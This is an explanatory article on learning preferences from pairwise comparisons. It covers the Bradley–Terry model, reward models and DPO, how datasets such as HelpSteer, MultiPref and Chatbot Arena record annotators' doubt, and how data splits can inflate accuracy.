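# Learning preferences from pairwise comparisons when annotators' confidence varies

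## Pairwise comparisons and the doubt behind them

In a pairwise comparison, a person looks at two items and records which one they prefer. The items can be paintings, search results, room temperatures or two answers from a chatbot. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone turned such judgments into a method of measurement in 1927. Preference learning, a branch of statistics and machine learning, grew out of the same idea. Researchers collect many comparisons, fit a model to them, and use the model to predict how people would judge pairs they have not seen. The best-known use of preference learning today is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a language model to give the kind of answers that people preferred.

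Annotators are sure of some answers and nearly guess at others, but most datasets record only which item won. Researchers who use the standard models of choice estimate the strength of a preference from how often people waver between the two items, so researchers who misread the doubt will misread the preference too.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

Annotators can say which of two items is better without sharing a rating scale. When people instead score each item, say from 1 to 5, they use the scale differently. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), even after careful training the scale can vary a good deal between participants, and within one participant from one day to another. An average score then mixes the quality of the item with the habits of the raters.

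People can make fewer mistakes when they compare two items directly than when they score each one, even though scores might seem to contain more information because they can be converted into comparisons but not recovered from them. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each task went to 100 people, who were randomly assigned either to give numbers or to pick the larger of two. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted mistakes. People who had estimated distances between cities got 46% of the converted comparisons wrong, against 17% for people who compared the distances directly. Direct comparison had the lower error and took less time in all seven tasks, so apparently people do not compare by scoring each item in their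 heads and subtracting.

Five of those tasks had right answers, though, which preferences lack. For the two closest to matters of taste, the researchers could only measure how often people disagreed with each other. The advantage there was smaller, with disagreement rates of 29% against 31% for advertising taglines and 22% against 27% for the relevance of image-search results.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence here on taste itself. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, both scored and compared the same 150 Chinese paintings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings from 0 to 1, was 0.795 for rankings built from comparisons and 0.697 for rankings built from scores. The experts made 45,900 comparisons and gave only 3,750 scores, but comparisons still produced higher agreement when the researchers equalised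 the number of judgments. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (Minni, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study with eight raters, also found higher agreement with comparisons, which were faster on average. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a study of computer-generated gestures, comparing took about six seconds less per page, although participants had no clear preference for either method.

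When an annotator picks A over B, the choice doesn't show whether A is slightly better or far better. To place their rankings on a 1-to-5 scale, Zhao and colleagues had to go back to the scores, using paintings on which the experts agreed. Scoring is therefore sometimes the better method. Shah and colleagues proved that the estimation error shrinks at the same rate under both methods as judgments accumulate, so the choice between them depends on how noisy each kind of judgment is. A later paper, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), shows that comparing is better when its noise is low enough relative to the noise in scores, and that how low depends on how widely the items differ in quality. If they differ enormously, the result of nearly every comparison is predictable and reveals little about how far apart the items are.

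The two methods can also give different results. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected scores from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for the same chatbot answers, and the two conflicted in 58% of 500 cases judged by humans. This figure overstates the disagreement, because two equal scores followed by a definite choice count as a conflict, and the annotators gave a large share of answers the top score. The conflicting pairs were also closer in perceived quality than the others. Still, some of the disagreement was real. People gave higher scores to denser answers but put accuracy first when they compared.

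### From hidden utilities to a probability

Suppose an annotator assigns a hidden number, the utility, to each item. A perfectly consistent annotator always picks the item with the higher utility, so their choices reveal only the order of the items. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) point out in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* that changing the utilities without changing their order leads to exactly the same choices. The choices therefore can't distinguish a utility gap of 1 from a gap of 100.

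Real annotators waver, and Thurstone's step was to add random error. At the moment of judgment, A feels worth u(A) plus some random amount, and B feels worth u(B) plus another. The annotator picks A if A's total is larger, in other words if the errors do not overturn the utility gap, u(A) − u(B). Let the two errors be independent and normally distributed, each with standard deviation s. Their difference is then normal as well, with standard deviation √2·s, and so

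P(A over B) = Φ(gap / (√2·s)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at a close cousin in 1952. Give each item a positive strength p, and let A win with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Write each strength as e^(u/s), divide top and bottom by p(A), and the result is

P(A over B) = σ(gap / s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap/s)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. The same formula follows from Thurstone's account if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, instead of a normal one. The two versions give similar numbers, and researchers usually choose whichever is more convenient.

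The divisor s is the noise scale. For a gap of 1 at noise scale 1, the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing the better item is 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. At noise scale 2, it is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. As s grows, choices approach coin flips, and as s shrinks to zero, the annotator becomes perfectly consistent. A gap of 2 at noise scale 2 also gives 73%, so choices alone cannot separate the gap from the noise scale. Researchers commonly set s to 1 and then ignore it. The zero point is arbitrary too, since adding 10 to every utility does not change any gap.

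To fit the model, a researcher looks for the utilities under which the recorded choices are most probable. That means maximising the log-likelihood, a sum over all comparisons:

Σ log σ((u(winner) − u(loser)) / s).

If 100 annotators compare one pair and 73 choose A, the log-likelihood is highest at a gap of about 1, with the noise scale set to 1. At a gap of 1, each vote for A adds −0.31 to the log-likelihood and each vote for B adds −1.31. The 27 votes for B keep the estimate finite. If all 100 annotators had chosen A, the log-likelihood would keep rising as the gap widened, and no finite gap would be best. A single comparison doesn't record the size of a preference, but the model can infer it from how inconsistent people's choices are.

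This works only if the inconsistency has the assumed form, and it may not. The error may come from the act of comparing, as when an annotator must choose between two things they cannot tell apart, or it may belong to an item and carry over into every comparison that includes it. The formulas for a single pair differ only by a factor of √2, but the difference matters over many pairs. In a simulation by Benavoli and Azzimonti, a model that ignored the shared error fitted the noise and was far too certain. More basically, there may be no set of utilities that reproduces the choices. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove that fitting a Bradley–Terry model then yields the nearest approximation to the observed choice rates, with the most weight on the pairs that annotators compared most often. The fit still produces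 a list of utilities, but the list does not show that they fail to reproduce the choices.

### Direction, strength, confidence and agreement

When an annotator chooses A over B, the click records only which one they prefer. It doesn't record preference strength (how much better they find A), confidence (how sure they are that they prefer A), or agreement (the share of annotators who would make the same choice). In everyday speech, a "clear" preference can mean any of these.

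A tenant who sleeps badly is choosing between two flats, and she strongly prefers the first because the agent has told her it is quiet. Her confidence is low, though, because she has only the agent's word and would want the other flat if he were wrong. Every week she also buys one brand of sparkling water over another. She has no doubt that she prefers it, but the preference is so weak that she would not pay a penny more for it. Her brother buys the same brand because the other makes him ill, so his preference is much stronger than hers even though they make the same choice.

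Confidence also does not guarantee the direction of a preference. A reader may be certain that the more fluent of two answers is better, then reverse the choice on learning that the answer contains a mistake. A diner who shrugs and points at the soup has still made the same choice as a regular who always orders it.

Agreement is a property of a group, and it can be a poor guide to the direction, strength or confidence of one person's preference. People asked about coriander may all answer quickly, confidently and with strong feeling, yet disagree because some love it and others find it tastes of soap. Nearly everyone takes the free biscuit that comes with coffee, but few would miss it. At a wine tasting, ten novices may all choose the heavier bottle even though each is quite unsure. And if 100 people vote 60 to 40, the majority's choice is the wrong one for 40 of them.

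The Bradley–Terry model uses one number to represent both an annotator's own doubt and disagreement between annotators. Suppose 100 annotators each compare A and B, and 62 choose A. Every annotator may lean slightly towards A and waver, or 62 may be certain of A and 38 equally certain of B. The model fits the same gap between A and B in both cases, about 0.5 at noise scale 1. A developer who wants to please these people should treat the two groups very differently. Splits of this size are common. When Bansal and colleagues checked a fourth annotator's comparisons against the majority of three others, they matched 62.7% of the time, with half credit where only one side had called the pair equal. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert lists whether such disagreement is noise or signal as one of the field's open questions.

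A decision can be hard even when the options are far from equal to the person choosing, though researchers often read the fitted gap as strength of preference and a gap near zero as a hard decision. The tenant's decision is hard because she lacks a fact, and she may value the flats very differently. A choice can also be hard because each item is much better than the other in some respect. Benavoli and Azzimonti give the example of a woman who wants one room temperature for exercise and another for relaxing, and whose choices conflict although neither wish is weak.

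### Three learners

Work on pairwise comparisons often uses three kinds of model. All of them use the likelihood above, or its version based on the normal distribution, but they represent utility differently.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which here describe how utility might depend on an item's features. The utilities of any finite set of items follow a joint normal distribution, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly similar items should have similar utilities. Comparisons then rule out the functions that fit badly. The remaining functions give an estimate for every item and a range of uncertainty, even for pairs that nobody has compared. In Benavoli and Azzimonti's room-temperature example, 18 and 20 degrees both remain plausible as the preferred temperature after 19 comparisons, but after 40 the model puts almost all the probability on 20.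 The model's certainty grows with the data and is separate from the annotator's own confidence. The method suits small datasets because, in its basic form, its computing time grows with the cube of the dataset's size.

A reward model is a neural network that scores AI outputs, and its scores are utilities. Developers usually start with a language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal state into one number for a prompt and an answer (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). They train it to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is the negative Bradley–Terry log-likelihood with the noise scale fixed at 1. A second model, the one people will talk to, then learns through reinforcement to produce answers that score well.

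Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It starts from the usual RLHF goal of maximising reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting away from a reference copy of the model. This goal has an exact solution, which can be rearranged to express the reward as β times the logarithm of a ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The ratio is the probability the trained model assigns to an answer divided by the probability the reference copy assigns to it. The prompt term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. Substituting this implicit reward into the Bradley–Terry likelihood lets the language model itself learn from the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

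In their standard forms, both language-model methods take only a winner and a loser as input. Lambert describes early work at the AI company Anthropic in which annotators used an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, but the developers reduced their ratings to binary labels before training the reward model. DPO likewise gives every pair equal weight, whether the annotator was certain or guessing.

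## What the main datasets record and what they leave out

Much of the information about annotators' doubt is lost before training starts, when researchers decide what to ask and which answers to publish. Some well-known datasets contain only choices. For others, researchers asked annotators to grade the strength of their preference or their confidence, but then filtered the answers in ways that removed many of the doubtful ones.

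### Sushi and Car

In the Sushi dataset, 5,000 people each ranked ten kinds of sushi by preference. The dataset also includes six features of each kind, such as price and taste. In *Inductive Pairwise Ranking*, Niranjan and Rajkumar (2017) used the rankings to calculate, for every pair of kinds, the share of people who preferred one to the other, and treated these shares as the truth a learning method should recover. But the shares mix each person's own doubt with disagreement between people, and the data can't separate the two because each person ranked the sushi only once.

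The Car dataset contains real pairwise choices from two studies on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe in *ConjointNet*. In the first, 60 people each judged all 45 pairs from a set of ten cars, making 2,700 choices. In the second, each person judged 38 of the 190 possible pairs of 20 cars. The cars differ in body type, transmission, engine capacity and fuel consumption, and in the second study also in the layout of engine and transmission. The data include each person's age, gender, education and region. For each pair, they record only which car the person chose, with no ties and no measure of preference strength or confidence.

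The first Car study contains indirect evidence of doubt in the form of cycles, where a person picks A over B, B over C and then C over A. Ten cars make 120 groups of three. Someone who clicked at random would produce cycles in about 30 of them, and a perfectly consistent person would produce none, so the number of cycles is a rough measure of how much a person wavers. It is rough because a person who looks at fuel in one pair and body type in another can also produce a cycle without wavering. In the second study, 38 randomly chosen pairs would cover only about nine complete groups of three per person, too few for a useful count.

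### When a ranking becomes 45 comparisons

A researcher can convert one person's ranking of ten kinds of sushi into 45 rows, one for each pair, with a winner and a loser in each. The 5,000 rankings then become 225,000 rows. The file looks like the Car data, but the respondents didn't make these comparisons one at a time.

The rewritten rows never contain a cycle. Of the about 35 trillion ways to answer 45 two-way questions, only 3.6 million correspond to an order of ten items. A person who loves tuna and can barely tell the next six kinds apart still has to rank those six, and the resulting rows are perfectly consistent. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to this one person's rows has no finite best-fitting utilities, just as a vote of 100 to 0 has no finite best-fitting gap, so the person looks like an annotator with a noise scale of zero.

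Splitting a ranking into pairwise rows also discards the items' positions. First place over tenth and fifth over sixth are each recorded as one win, although the choice between fifth and sixth was probably much closer. Positions are an imperfect guide to strength of preference, since a person may love the first item and care little about the rest, but a ranking contains no other indication of it.

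A further problem is that the 45 rows look like 45 independent pieces of evidence. The usual model for whole rankings is the Plackett–Luce model, which Shi (2026), in *Population-Level Generative Modeling for Ranking Data*, uses to generate artificial rankings. In this model a person picks a favourite from all the items, then a favourite from those that remain, and so on. For three items, with the noise scale set to 1, the probability of the order A, B, C is

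e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B) + e^u(C)) × e^u(B) / (e^u(B) + e^u(C)).

For any single pair, this model gives exactly the Bradley–Terry probability. The two models differ once a researcher multiplies the probabilities of several pairs as if the pairs were independent. Suppose a person likes A, B and C equally. Under Plackett–Luce, each of the six possible orders has probability 1/6. Three independent comparisons give each order only 1/8, and the remaining 2/8 goes to the two cycles, which no ranking can contain. The rows also depend on each other. If we learn that the person put A above B, the chance that they put A above C rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

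Because each pair has the right probability on its own, a Bradley–Terry fit to many people's rows can still recover the utilities of a Plackett–Luce model, but it will understate the uncertainty in those estimates. For ten equally liked items, the true variance of the estimates is 11/3 times what the formula for independent comparisons gives, so the error bars are only about half as wide as they should be. One person's 45 rows then carry about as much information as 12 independent comparisons.

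### Confidence in the Material Attribute Ranking Dataset

The Material Attribute Ranking Dataset is one of the few whose annotators were asked how sure they were. Liu and Okatani (2019), in *Evaluating Artificial Systems for Pairwise Ranking Tasks Sensitive to Individual Differences*, built it from 1,000 photographs of materials. Annotators saw two photographs and judged which one ranked higher on one of thirteen attributes, including glossy, hard, fragile, wet and beautiful. Apart from "beautiful", these attributes describe how things look rather than what people like, but as with preferences, people can disagree about them without anyone being wrong.

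The dataset has 1,000 training pairs and 300 test pairs for each attribute. Five Mechanical Turk workers judged each pair, choosing the first image, the second image or "unable to decide". Liu and Okatani dropped training pairs if three or more workers were unable to decide, and test pairs if at least one was.

Liu and Okatani asked about confidence only in a second round, when ten more workers judged each test pair for which all five original workers had chosen the same image. The new workers had no "unable to decide" option, and they rated themselves "Not confident", "Somewhat confident" or "Very confident". The simplest estimate from a unanimous vote is that everyone will always choose that image, and Liu and Okatani wanted the confidence ratings to soften that estimate.

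The dataset has no confidence ratings for any pair on which the first five workers disagreed, so the ratings cover the pairs where doubt is probably rarest. They still include some close pairs, since five workers guessing at random would all agree one time in 16. Liu and Okatani distinguish between people who disagree confidently and people who disagree because they are unsure, but without ratings for the pairs that caused disagreement, nobody can use the dataset to tell the two apart. The training pairs have no confidence ratings either, so nobody can use this dataset on its own to train a model on stated confidence.

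### Strength in the two HelpSteer datasets

HelpSteer2-Preference and HelpSteer3-Preference come from the chip company NVIDIA, and both record preference strength. Annotators read a prompt and two chatbot answers, then choose one of these options and write a short justification:

- −3: Response 1 is much better
- −2: Response 1 is better
- −1: Response 1 is slightly better
- 1: Response 2 is slightly better
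- 2: Response 2 is better
- 3: Response 2 is much better
- −100: neither response is valid

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) omits an "equally good" option from its scale to discourage fence-sitting and to make annotators look harder for small differences. An annotator who sees no difference still has to pick a side, and will presumably pick "slightly better", so that answer covers both small real preferences and guesses.

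HelpSteer2 shows some evidence of guessing. Response 2 won 41.6% of the pairs and Response 1 won 36.5%. Most of this difference comes from the "slightly better" pairs, where Response 2 led by 18.5% to 14.8%. Annotators who saw no difference may have favoured the response they read last. Wang and colleagues mention such an effect, but also note that stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

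HelpSteer2-Preference has 9,125 pairs, or 7,118 after its makers remove those with an overall score of 0. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report 40,476 pairs in *HelpSteer3-Preference* and more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. The pairs cover general questions, science and mathematics, programming, and 13 languages other than English. Three to five people judged each pair.

Different groups of annotators use the scale differently. The company Scale AI supplied annotators for the general, science and programming questions, and their overall scores cluster around −2 and 2. Annotators for the other languages came from another company, Translated, and their scores cluster around 0. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people to answer more or less boldly, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and the answers more alike. So a 2 from one part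 of the dataset may not mean the same as a 2 from another.

#### How the judgments were merged

The makers of HelpSteer3 turned the three to five judgments into one score in four steps:

1. They removed the pair if any annotator had chosen "neither response is valid".
2. They kept the three judgments closest to each other and dropped the rest.
3. They removed the pair if those three judgments still spanned more than 2 points.
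4. They averaged the three and rounded to the nearest whole number.

If five people answer −2, −2, −1, 1 and 3, the three closest judgments are −2, −2 and −1. Their average of −1.67 rounds to −2, which becomes the pair's score. Two of the five preferred the other response, one of them strongly, but the score doesn't reflect their answers.

These steps also ensure that whenever a pair has a winner, all the judgments behind its score favor the same response. Annotators cannot answer 0, so the smallest possible disagreement about which response is better is between −1 and 1, which already uses the full 2 points that the filter allows. The only mixed results that can survive are therefore (−1, −1, 1) and (1, 1, −1), and both round to 0.

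A score of 0 means that annotators chose "slightly better" in opposite directions, and none of them said that the responses were equal. How often this happens depends partly on how many people judged the pair. If three annotators see no difference and choose "slightly better" at random, the score is 0 three times out of four. With five, at least three always choose the same response, so the pair always gets a winner. Wang and colleagues left out the zeros when they trained reward models on either dataset. In the HelpSteer2 paper, they call the zeros "low-confidence preferences", although nobody had asked the annotators about confidence.

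The filter greatly increases measured agreement. The HelpSteer teams measure agreement with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly, and which penalises large disagreements most. For HelpSteer2-Preference, kappa was 0.489 for the raw judgments. It rose to 0.843 after the makers removed outlying judgments and pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 after they also removed the zeros. HelpSteer3's kappa of 0.890 was also calculated on filtered data, so it mostly reflects the filtering and is a poor estimate of how often two annotators agree.

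Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) show in *Diverging Preferences* how much disagreement such filters can hide. They inferred annotators' preferences in about 12,000 unfiltered HelpSteer2 pairs from the separate helpfulness scores each annotator gave the two responses. In 24% of pairs, annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. In 15%, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

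#### A test that the filter decides in advance

Later researchers can easily mistake an effect of the filter for a fact about people. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) tested whether strong preferences are more reproducible than weak ones. They took the individual judgments released with HelpSteer3 and hid one at a time. Whenever the remaining annotators preferred the same response, they checked whether the hidden annotator preferred it too. The hidden annotator agreed in all 3,929 cases where the others' average strength was above 1.5, and in 96.35% of the 3,236 cases where it was 1.5 or less.

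Khorasani and colleagues warn that the 100% figures don't mean universal agreement, but still take the difference as support for the strength labels. The filter would produce that difference anyway, because it keeps a dissenting judgment only alongside two answers of "slightly better", so every dissent falls in the weak group.

The numbers fit this explanation exactly. The test used 7,165 hidden judgments from 2,467 pairs. A pair with three judgments supplies three usable cases if they are unanimous, but only the dissenting one if they split two to one. The totals match if 2,349 pairs were unanimous and 118 were split, and 118 dissents out of 3,236 cases is the 3.65% that the researchers found. Stronger preferences may well be more reproducible, but testing this requires the judgments that the filter removed.

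### Several kinds of evidence in MultiPref

MultiPref records more about annotators' doubt than the other datasets here. It contains about 10,000 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by four people. They chose the answer they preferred or called a tie, and marked any preference as clear or slight. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) count 227 crowdworkers, 5,323 prompts and 10,461 different answers, but Zhang and colleagues report 189 annotators, who made an average of 225 judgments each.

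The annotators also judged which answer was more helpful, truthful and harmless, and gave reasons for their preferences. The dataset identifies each annotator and includes response times, so researchers can compare each person's slow and fast answers. However, the extra questions lengthen the response times, and Kaufmann and colleagues suspect that this hides any link between speed and strength of preference.

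Agreement between annotators is low. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.268 and found diverging preferences, by the definition they used for HelpSteer2, in 39% of pairs. Not all of this disagreement reflects doubt. In a sample of these pairs, they found that the length of the answers played a part in 38% and errors in the answers in only 14%. The clear and slight labels help identify doubt, since two clear preferences in opposite directions look more like a difference in taste than like two guesses.

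MultiPref doesn't ask about confidence, though, so as in HelpSteer, a slight preference may or may not be a confident one.

### Arena votes

In an arena, the annotators are ordinary users. A user types a question, two anonymous chatbots answer, and the user votes for one of them. The best-known arena is Chatbot Arena, where users can also vote for a tie. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) describes a public release of about 55,000 votes on 64 models. Each record contains the question, the two answers, the names of the models and the vote. Voting is optional, so a user who can't decide may leave without voting, and the records don't include such cases.

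Human votes on the Chatbot Arena platform do not record how much better the chosen response is. However, the paper that presents the platform, *Chatbot Arena* (2024), includes instructions for an AI judge that distinguish "slightly better" from "significantly better".

Ties are common in arenas. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) looked at pairs of models with at least 200 votes that picked a winner. In the median pair, 11.4% of votes were ties, rising to 21.1% among closely matched models. These rates are for pairs of models, not pairs of answers. Two equally good models can give one user a good answer and a bad one, and each pair of answers normally gets only one vote, from the person who asked the question.

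A tie can mean that the user found both answers excellent, found both useless, or couldn't tell them apart. *RSI Arena* (2026), an experiment that ran for four days at a conference in San Francisco and online, separated out one of these cases with a fourth option, "both are bad". Of the 1,291 votes its organisers accepted, 1,003 picked a winner, 159 were ties and 129 were "both are bad". So 22% of votes had no winner, and nearly half of those came from people who disliked both answers.

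The organisers rejected 394 other votes. They counted a vote only if the visitor had had time to read both answers, and they ignored votes from browsers that mostly failed this check. This is a sensible way to remove careless votes, but it may also remove votes from people who saw at once that one answer was wrong. Researchers studying fast decisions would need the rejected votes.

### What each dataset contains

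The table shows which signs of doubt each dataset contains. "Several people" means different annotators judged the same pair. None of these datasets is designed to have the same person judge a pair twice, as in test–retest studies, so none can be used to directly separate one person's inconsistency from differences between people.

| Dataset | Strength | Confidence | Ties | Response time per comparison | Several people | Annotator identity |
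|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Rank positions only | No | No | No | 5,000, through their rankings | Yes, one ranking each |
| Car | No | No | No | No | 60 in the first study | Yes |
| Material Attribute Ranking | No | Three levels, only on unanimous test pairs | "Unable to decide" in the first round | No | 5, plus 10 on unanimous test pairs | Unclear |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Three levels | No | No, but merging can give 0 | Unclear | 3–5, then filtered | Unclear |
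| HelpSteer3-Preference | Three levels | No | No, but merging can give 0 | Unclear | 3–5, then filtered | Unclear |
| MultiPref | Two levels | No | Yes | Yes, with extra questions included | 4 | Yes |
| Chatbot Arena (55,000 votes) | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| RSI Arena | No | No | Yes, plus "both are bad" | Used to screen votes | No | By browser, to screen votes |

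## How a preference-learning method is tested on such data

Researchers test a preference-learning method by hiding some of the recorded choices, fitting the model to the rest, and measuring the share of hidden choices it predicts correctly, called the held-out accuracy. Random guessing scores about 50%, and the best possible score is usually well below 100% because annotators are inconsistent and disagree with each other.

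*Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2018) describes a typical test on the Car data, in which 60 people each judged all 45 pairs of ten cars. Their program, ILASP3, searches for a short list of rules, in order of importance, that explains as many of one person's choices as possible. For one person, it put hybrids first, then automatic sedans, then small engines. The researchers divided each person's 45 choices into ten groups, hid each group in turn, and used rules learned from the other nine to predict the hidden choices. ILASP3 predicted 88.0% of them correctly. An earlier study reported 83.2% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier, and 74.7% for a decision tree.

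### Three ways to split the data

If a person chose A over B and B over C, a model that has seen both choices can predict A over C without knowing anything about cars. Law and colleagues point out this flaw in their own test, which they had based on the earlier study. In a perfectly consistent ranking of ten items, nine of the 45 pairs are neighbours, and the other 36 have at least one item between them. If a researcher hides one choice, the other 44 are enough to infer it in 36 cases, or 80%. Hiding four or five choices at once lowers the share to about 77%, because some of the choices needed for the inference are also hidden.

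Law and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 60 of the Sushi rankings, where ILASP3 scored 84% and three other methods scored between 76% and 81%. A program that only combined recorded choices (if someone chose A over B and B over C, it would predict A over C) and guessed at random when it couldn't would score about 88%. So scoring 84% on this test is not enough to show that a method has learned what people like about sushi.

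A stricter test splits the data by item. Law and colleagues hid all nine of a person's choices that involved one car and trained on the 36 choices among the other nine cars. ILASP3's accuracy fell only from 88.0% to 86.3%, probably because its rules use features that the hidden car shares with the others. A Bradley–Terry model that gives each car its own utility would have no utility for the hidden car, so its predictions would be no better than chance.

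Researchers can also split the data by annotator, holding out all of some annotators' answers. This tests whether a model can predict the choices of new annotators, but not whether it can judge new items. In the Car data, a model trained on 50 annotators would see every pair 50 times, and could predict the other ten annotators' choices well by repeating the majority's choice for each pair. To test a method on new annotators and new items together, researchers have to hold out both.

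| What researchers hide | What the model has still seen | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random comparisons | The same people and items, and often choices that imply the hidden one | The model can fill gaps in a known person's answers |
| Every comparison with certain items | The same people | The model can judge new items for people it knows |
| Every comparison by certain people | The same items, and often the same pairs | The model can predict strangers' choices between known items |

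Comparisons form a network, with items as points and judgments as links. *Network Report* (2022), a guide to documenting network datasets, describes random splitting of links as the main cause of leaks between training and test data. Datasets for language models can have the same problem. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs but only about 5,300 prompts, so a prompt appears in about two pairs on average. Randomly splitting the pairs will leave many test prompts in the training data. Randomly splitting the individual judgments is worse, because four people judged each pair and the same pair can end up in both the training and test data.

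A leak of this kind can account for most of a result. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, trained small classifiers to predict from a language model's internal state which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred. In the first version of the paper, one classifier scored 84.5%, but its test rows came from the same pairs as its training rows. When Kirin split the data by pair, the score fell to 61.5%. Another classifier had scored 95.2% because Kirin always showed it the preferred reply first. It favoured the first reply in 75.8% of pairs regardless of order, and when Kirin averaged over both orders, it scored 64.7%. The corrected scores still beat picking the longer reply, which is right about 52% of the time.

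The data can also be split by date. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 20,160 votes about AI-built websites and tested it on later votes. The test websites came from newer and more capable systems than the training websites, as they would when a reward model is in use.

### Stand-ins for the true utility

Held-out accuracy measures how well a model predicts choices. Researchers often also want to know whether the model has recovered the utilities behind those choices. They can't observe a real person's utilities directly, so they use three main substitutes.

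One way to test a method is to fit a model to real data and treat the result as the truth. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2013) did this in *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* to compare rules for deciding whom to survey next. They fitted a model to 1,000 of the Sushi rankings and measured how close the estimates under each rule came to the fitted parameters. But the methods under test assumed the same kind of model, so the experiment couldn't show how well they would work when people don't fit it, as is often the case. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, developed tests for cycles that no set of utilities can explain, and found many in real data. They note that researchers rarely check for this.

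Another substitute is the vote of a large group. Niranjan and Rajkumar treated the vote shares in both the Sushi and Car data as the truth. The 5,000 Sushi respondents give fairly precise shares, but the Car data come from only 60 people. If 53% of the wider population prefers one car to another, a random sample of 60 will show the wrong majority about 28% of the time and a tie another 9%. A method that recovered the population's preference would then be penalized. Even a precise group share can mispredict the preference of an individual member.

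Some researchers instead treat each person's recorded answers as their exact preferences, and simulate users who always answer consistently with them. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026), in *When to Ask a Question*, did this with the Sushi rankings to study how many questions a chatbot should ask before it guesses the rest of the answers. They coded each person's top two kinds of sushi as 1 and the other eight as 0, so a person's third favourite counts the same as their least favourite.

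The third substitute is to invent the annotators as well. *B-Pref* (2021) is an early benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, where a learner practises a task in a simulator and an annotator compares short clips of its attempts. The simulator has a true reward for every moment, so a program can add up the rewards in each clip and play the annotator. B-Pref's programs imitate several human failings, which *RIME* (2024), a later paper on learning from wrong labels, defines compactly:

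- **Oracle:** always picks the clip with the higher total reward.
- **Stochastic:** picks at random, with a higher chance for the better clip, as in the Bradley–Terry model.
- **Myopic:** gives more weight to the end of a clip, multiplying the reward from t steps before the end by γ^t, with γ below 1.
- **Equal:** records a tie if the two totals differ by less than a threshold.
- **Skip:** declines to answer if both totals are below a threshold.
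- **Mistake:** gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability ε.

These programs represent doubt in different ways. The "equal" annotator calls a tie when the clips are close. The "skip" annotator declines to choose when both clips are bad, so it would never skip two excellent clips, however alike. The "mistake" annotator errs as often on obvious pairs as on close ones. Real annotators are least sure about close pairs, so a method that works well with random mistakes may still handle real doubt badly.

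With simulated annotators, researchers can score a model against the truth instead of against noisy answers. In artificial tests by Law and colleagues, ILASP3 scored well over 90% even when 20% of its training examples had the wrong label. If the test labels had been equally noisy, no method could have averaged more than 80%.

Simulated annotators can also be far more reliable than their designers intend. *ABC-Align* (2026) describes the noise in its artificial preferences as making roughly 30% of pairs ambiguous. With the stated settings, however, the noise would reverse fewer than 3% of the labels, because the utility gap is typically about 6 and the noise only 0.5. Bansal and colleagues found far more disagreement among real annotators.

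A simulation is also more convincing if the choices come from a different model than the one the learner assumes. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank, their method for learning from response times, on two kinds of simulated people, who decided in different ways but each made errors about 8% of the time.

### The highest accuracy a model can expect

Suppose annotators make their usual choice 95% of the time on half the pairs in a test, and 60% of the time on the other half. A model that knows the usual choice for every pair will match 95% of the recorded choices in the clear half and 60% in the doubtful half, which gives

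(95% + 60%) / 2 = 77.5%.

No other strategy has a higher expected accuracy, because the less common choice on a doubtful pair is right only 40% of the time. A model may score above 77.5% on a small test, but only by luck.

If the researchers delete the doubtful half, the ceiling rises to 95%, although no model has improved. An imperfect model's score rises too. If a model picks the usual side in 90% of pairs of each kind, it scores 86% on the clear pairs and 58% on the doubtful ones, so its overall score is 72% before the deletion and 86% after.

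The 95% and 60% in this example are the shares of answers that fall on the usual side. Researchers who ask people the same question twice instead measure how often the two answers match. If q is the share of usual answers, the match rate is q² + (1 − q)², because two answers match when both are usual or both are unusual. Match rates of 95% and 60% therefore correspond to usual shares of about 97% and 72%. If the 95% and 60% were match rates, the ceiling would be about 85%.

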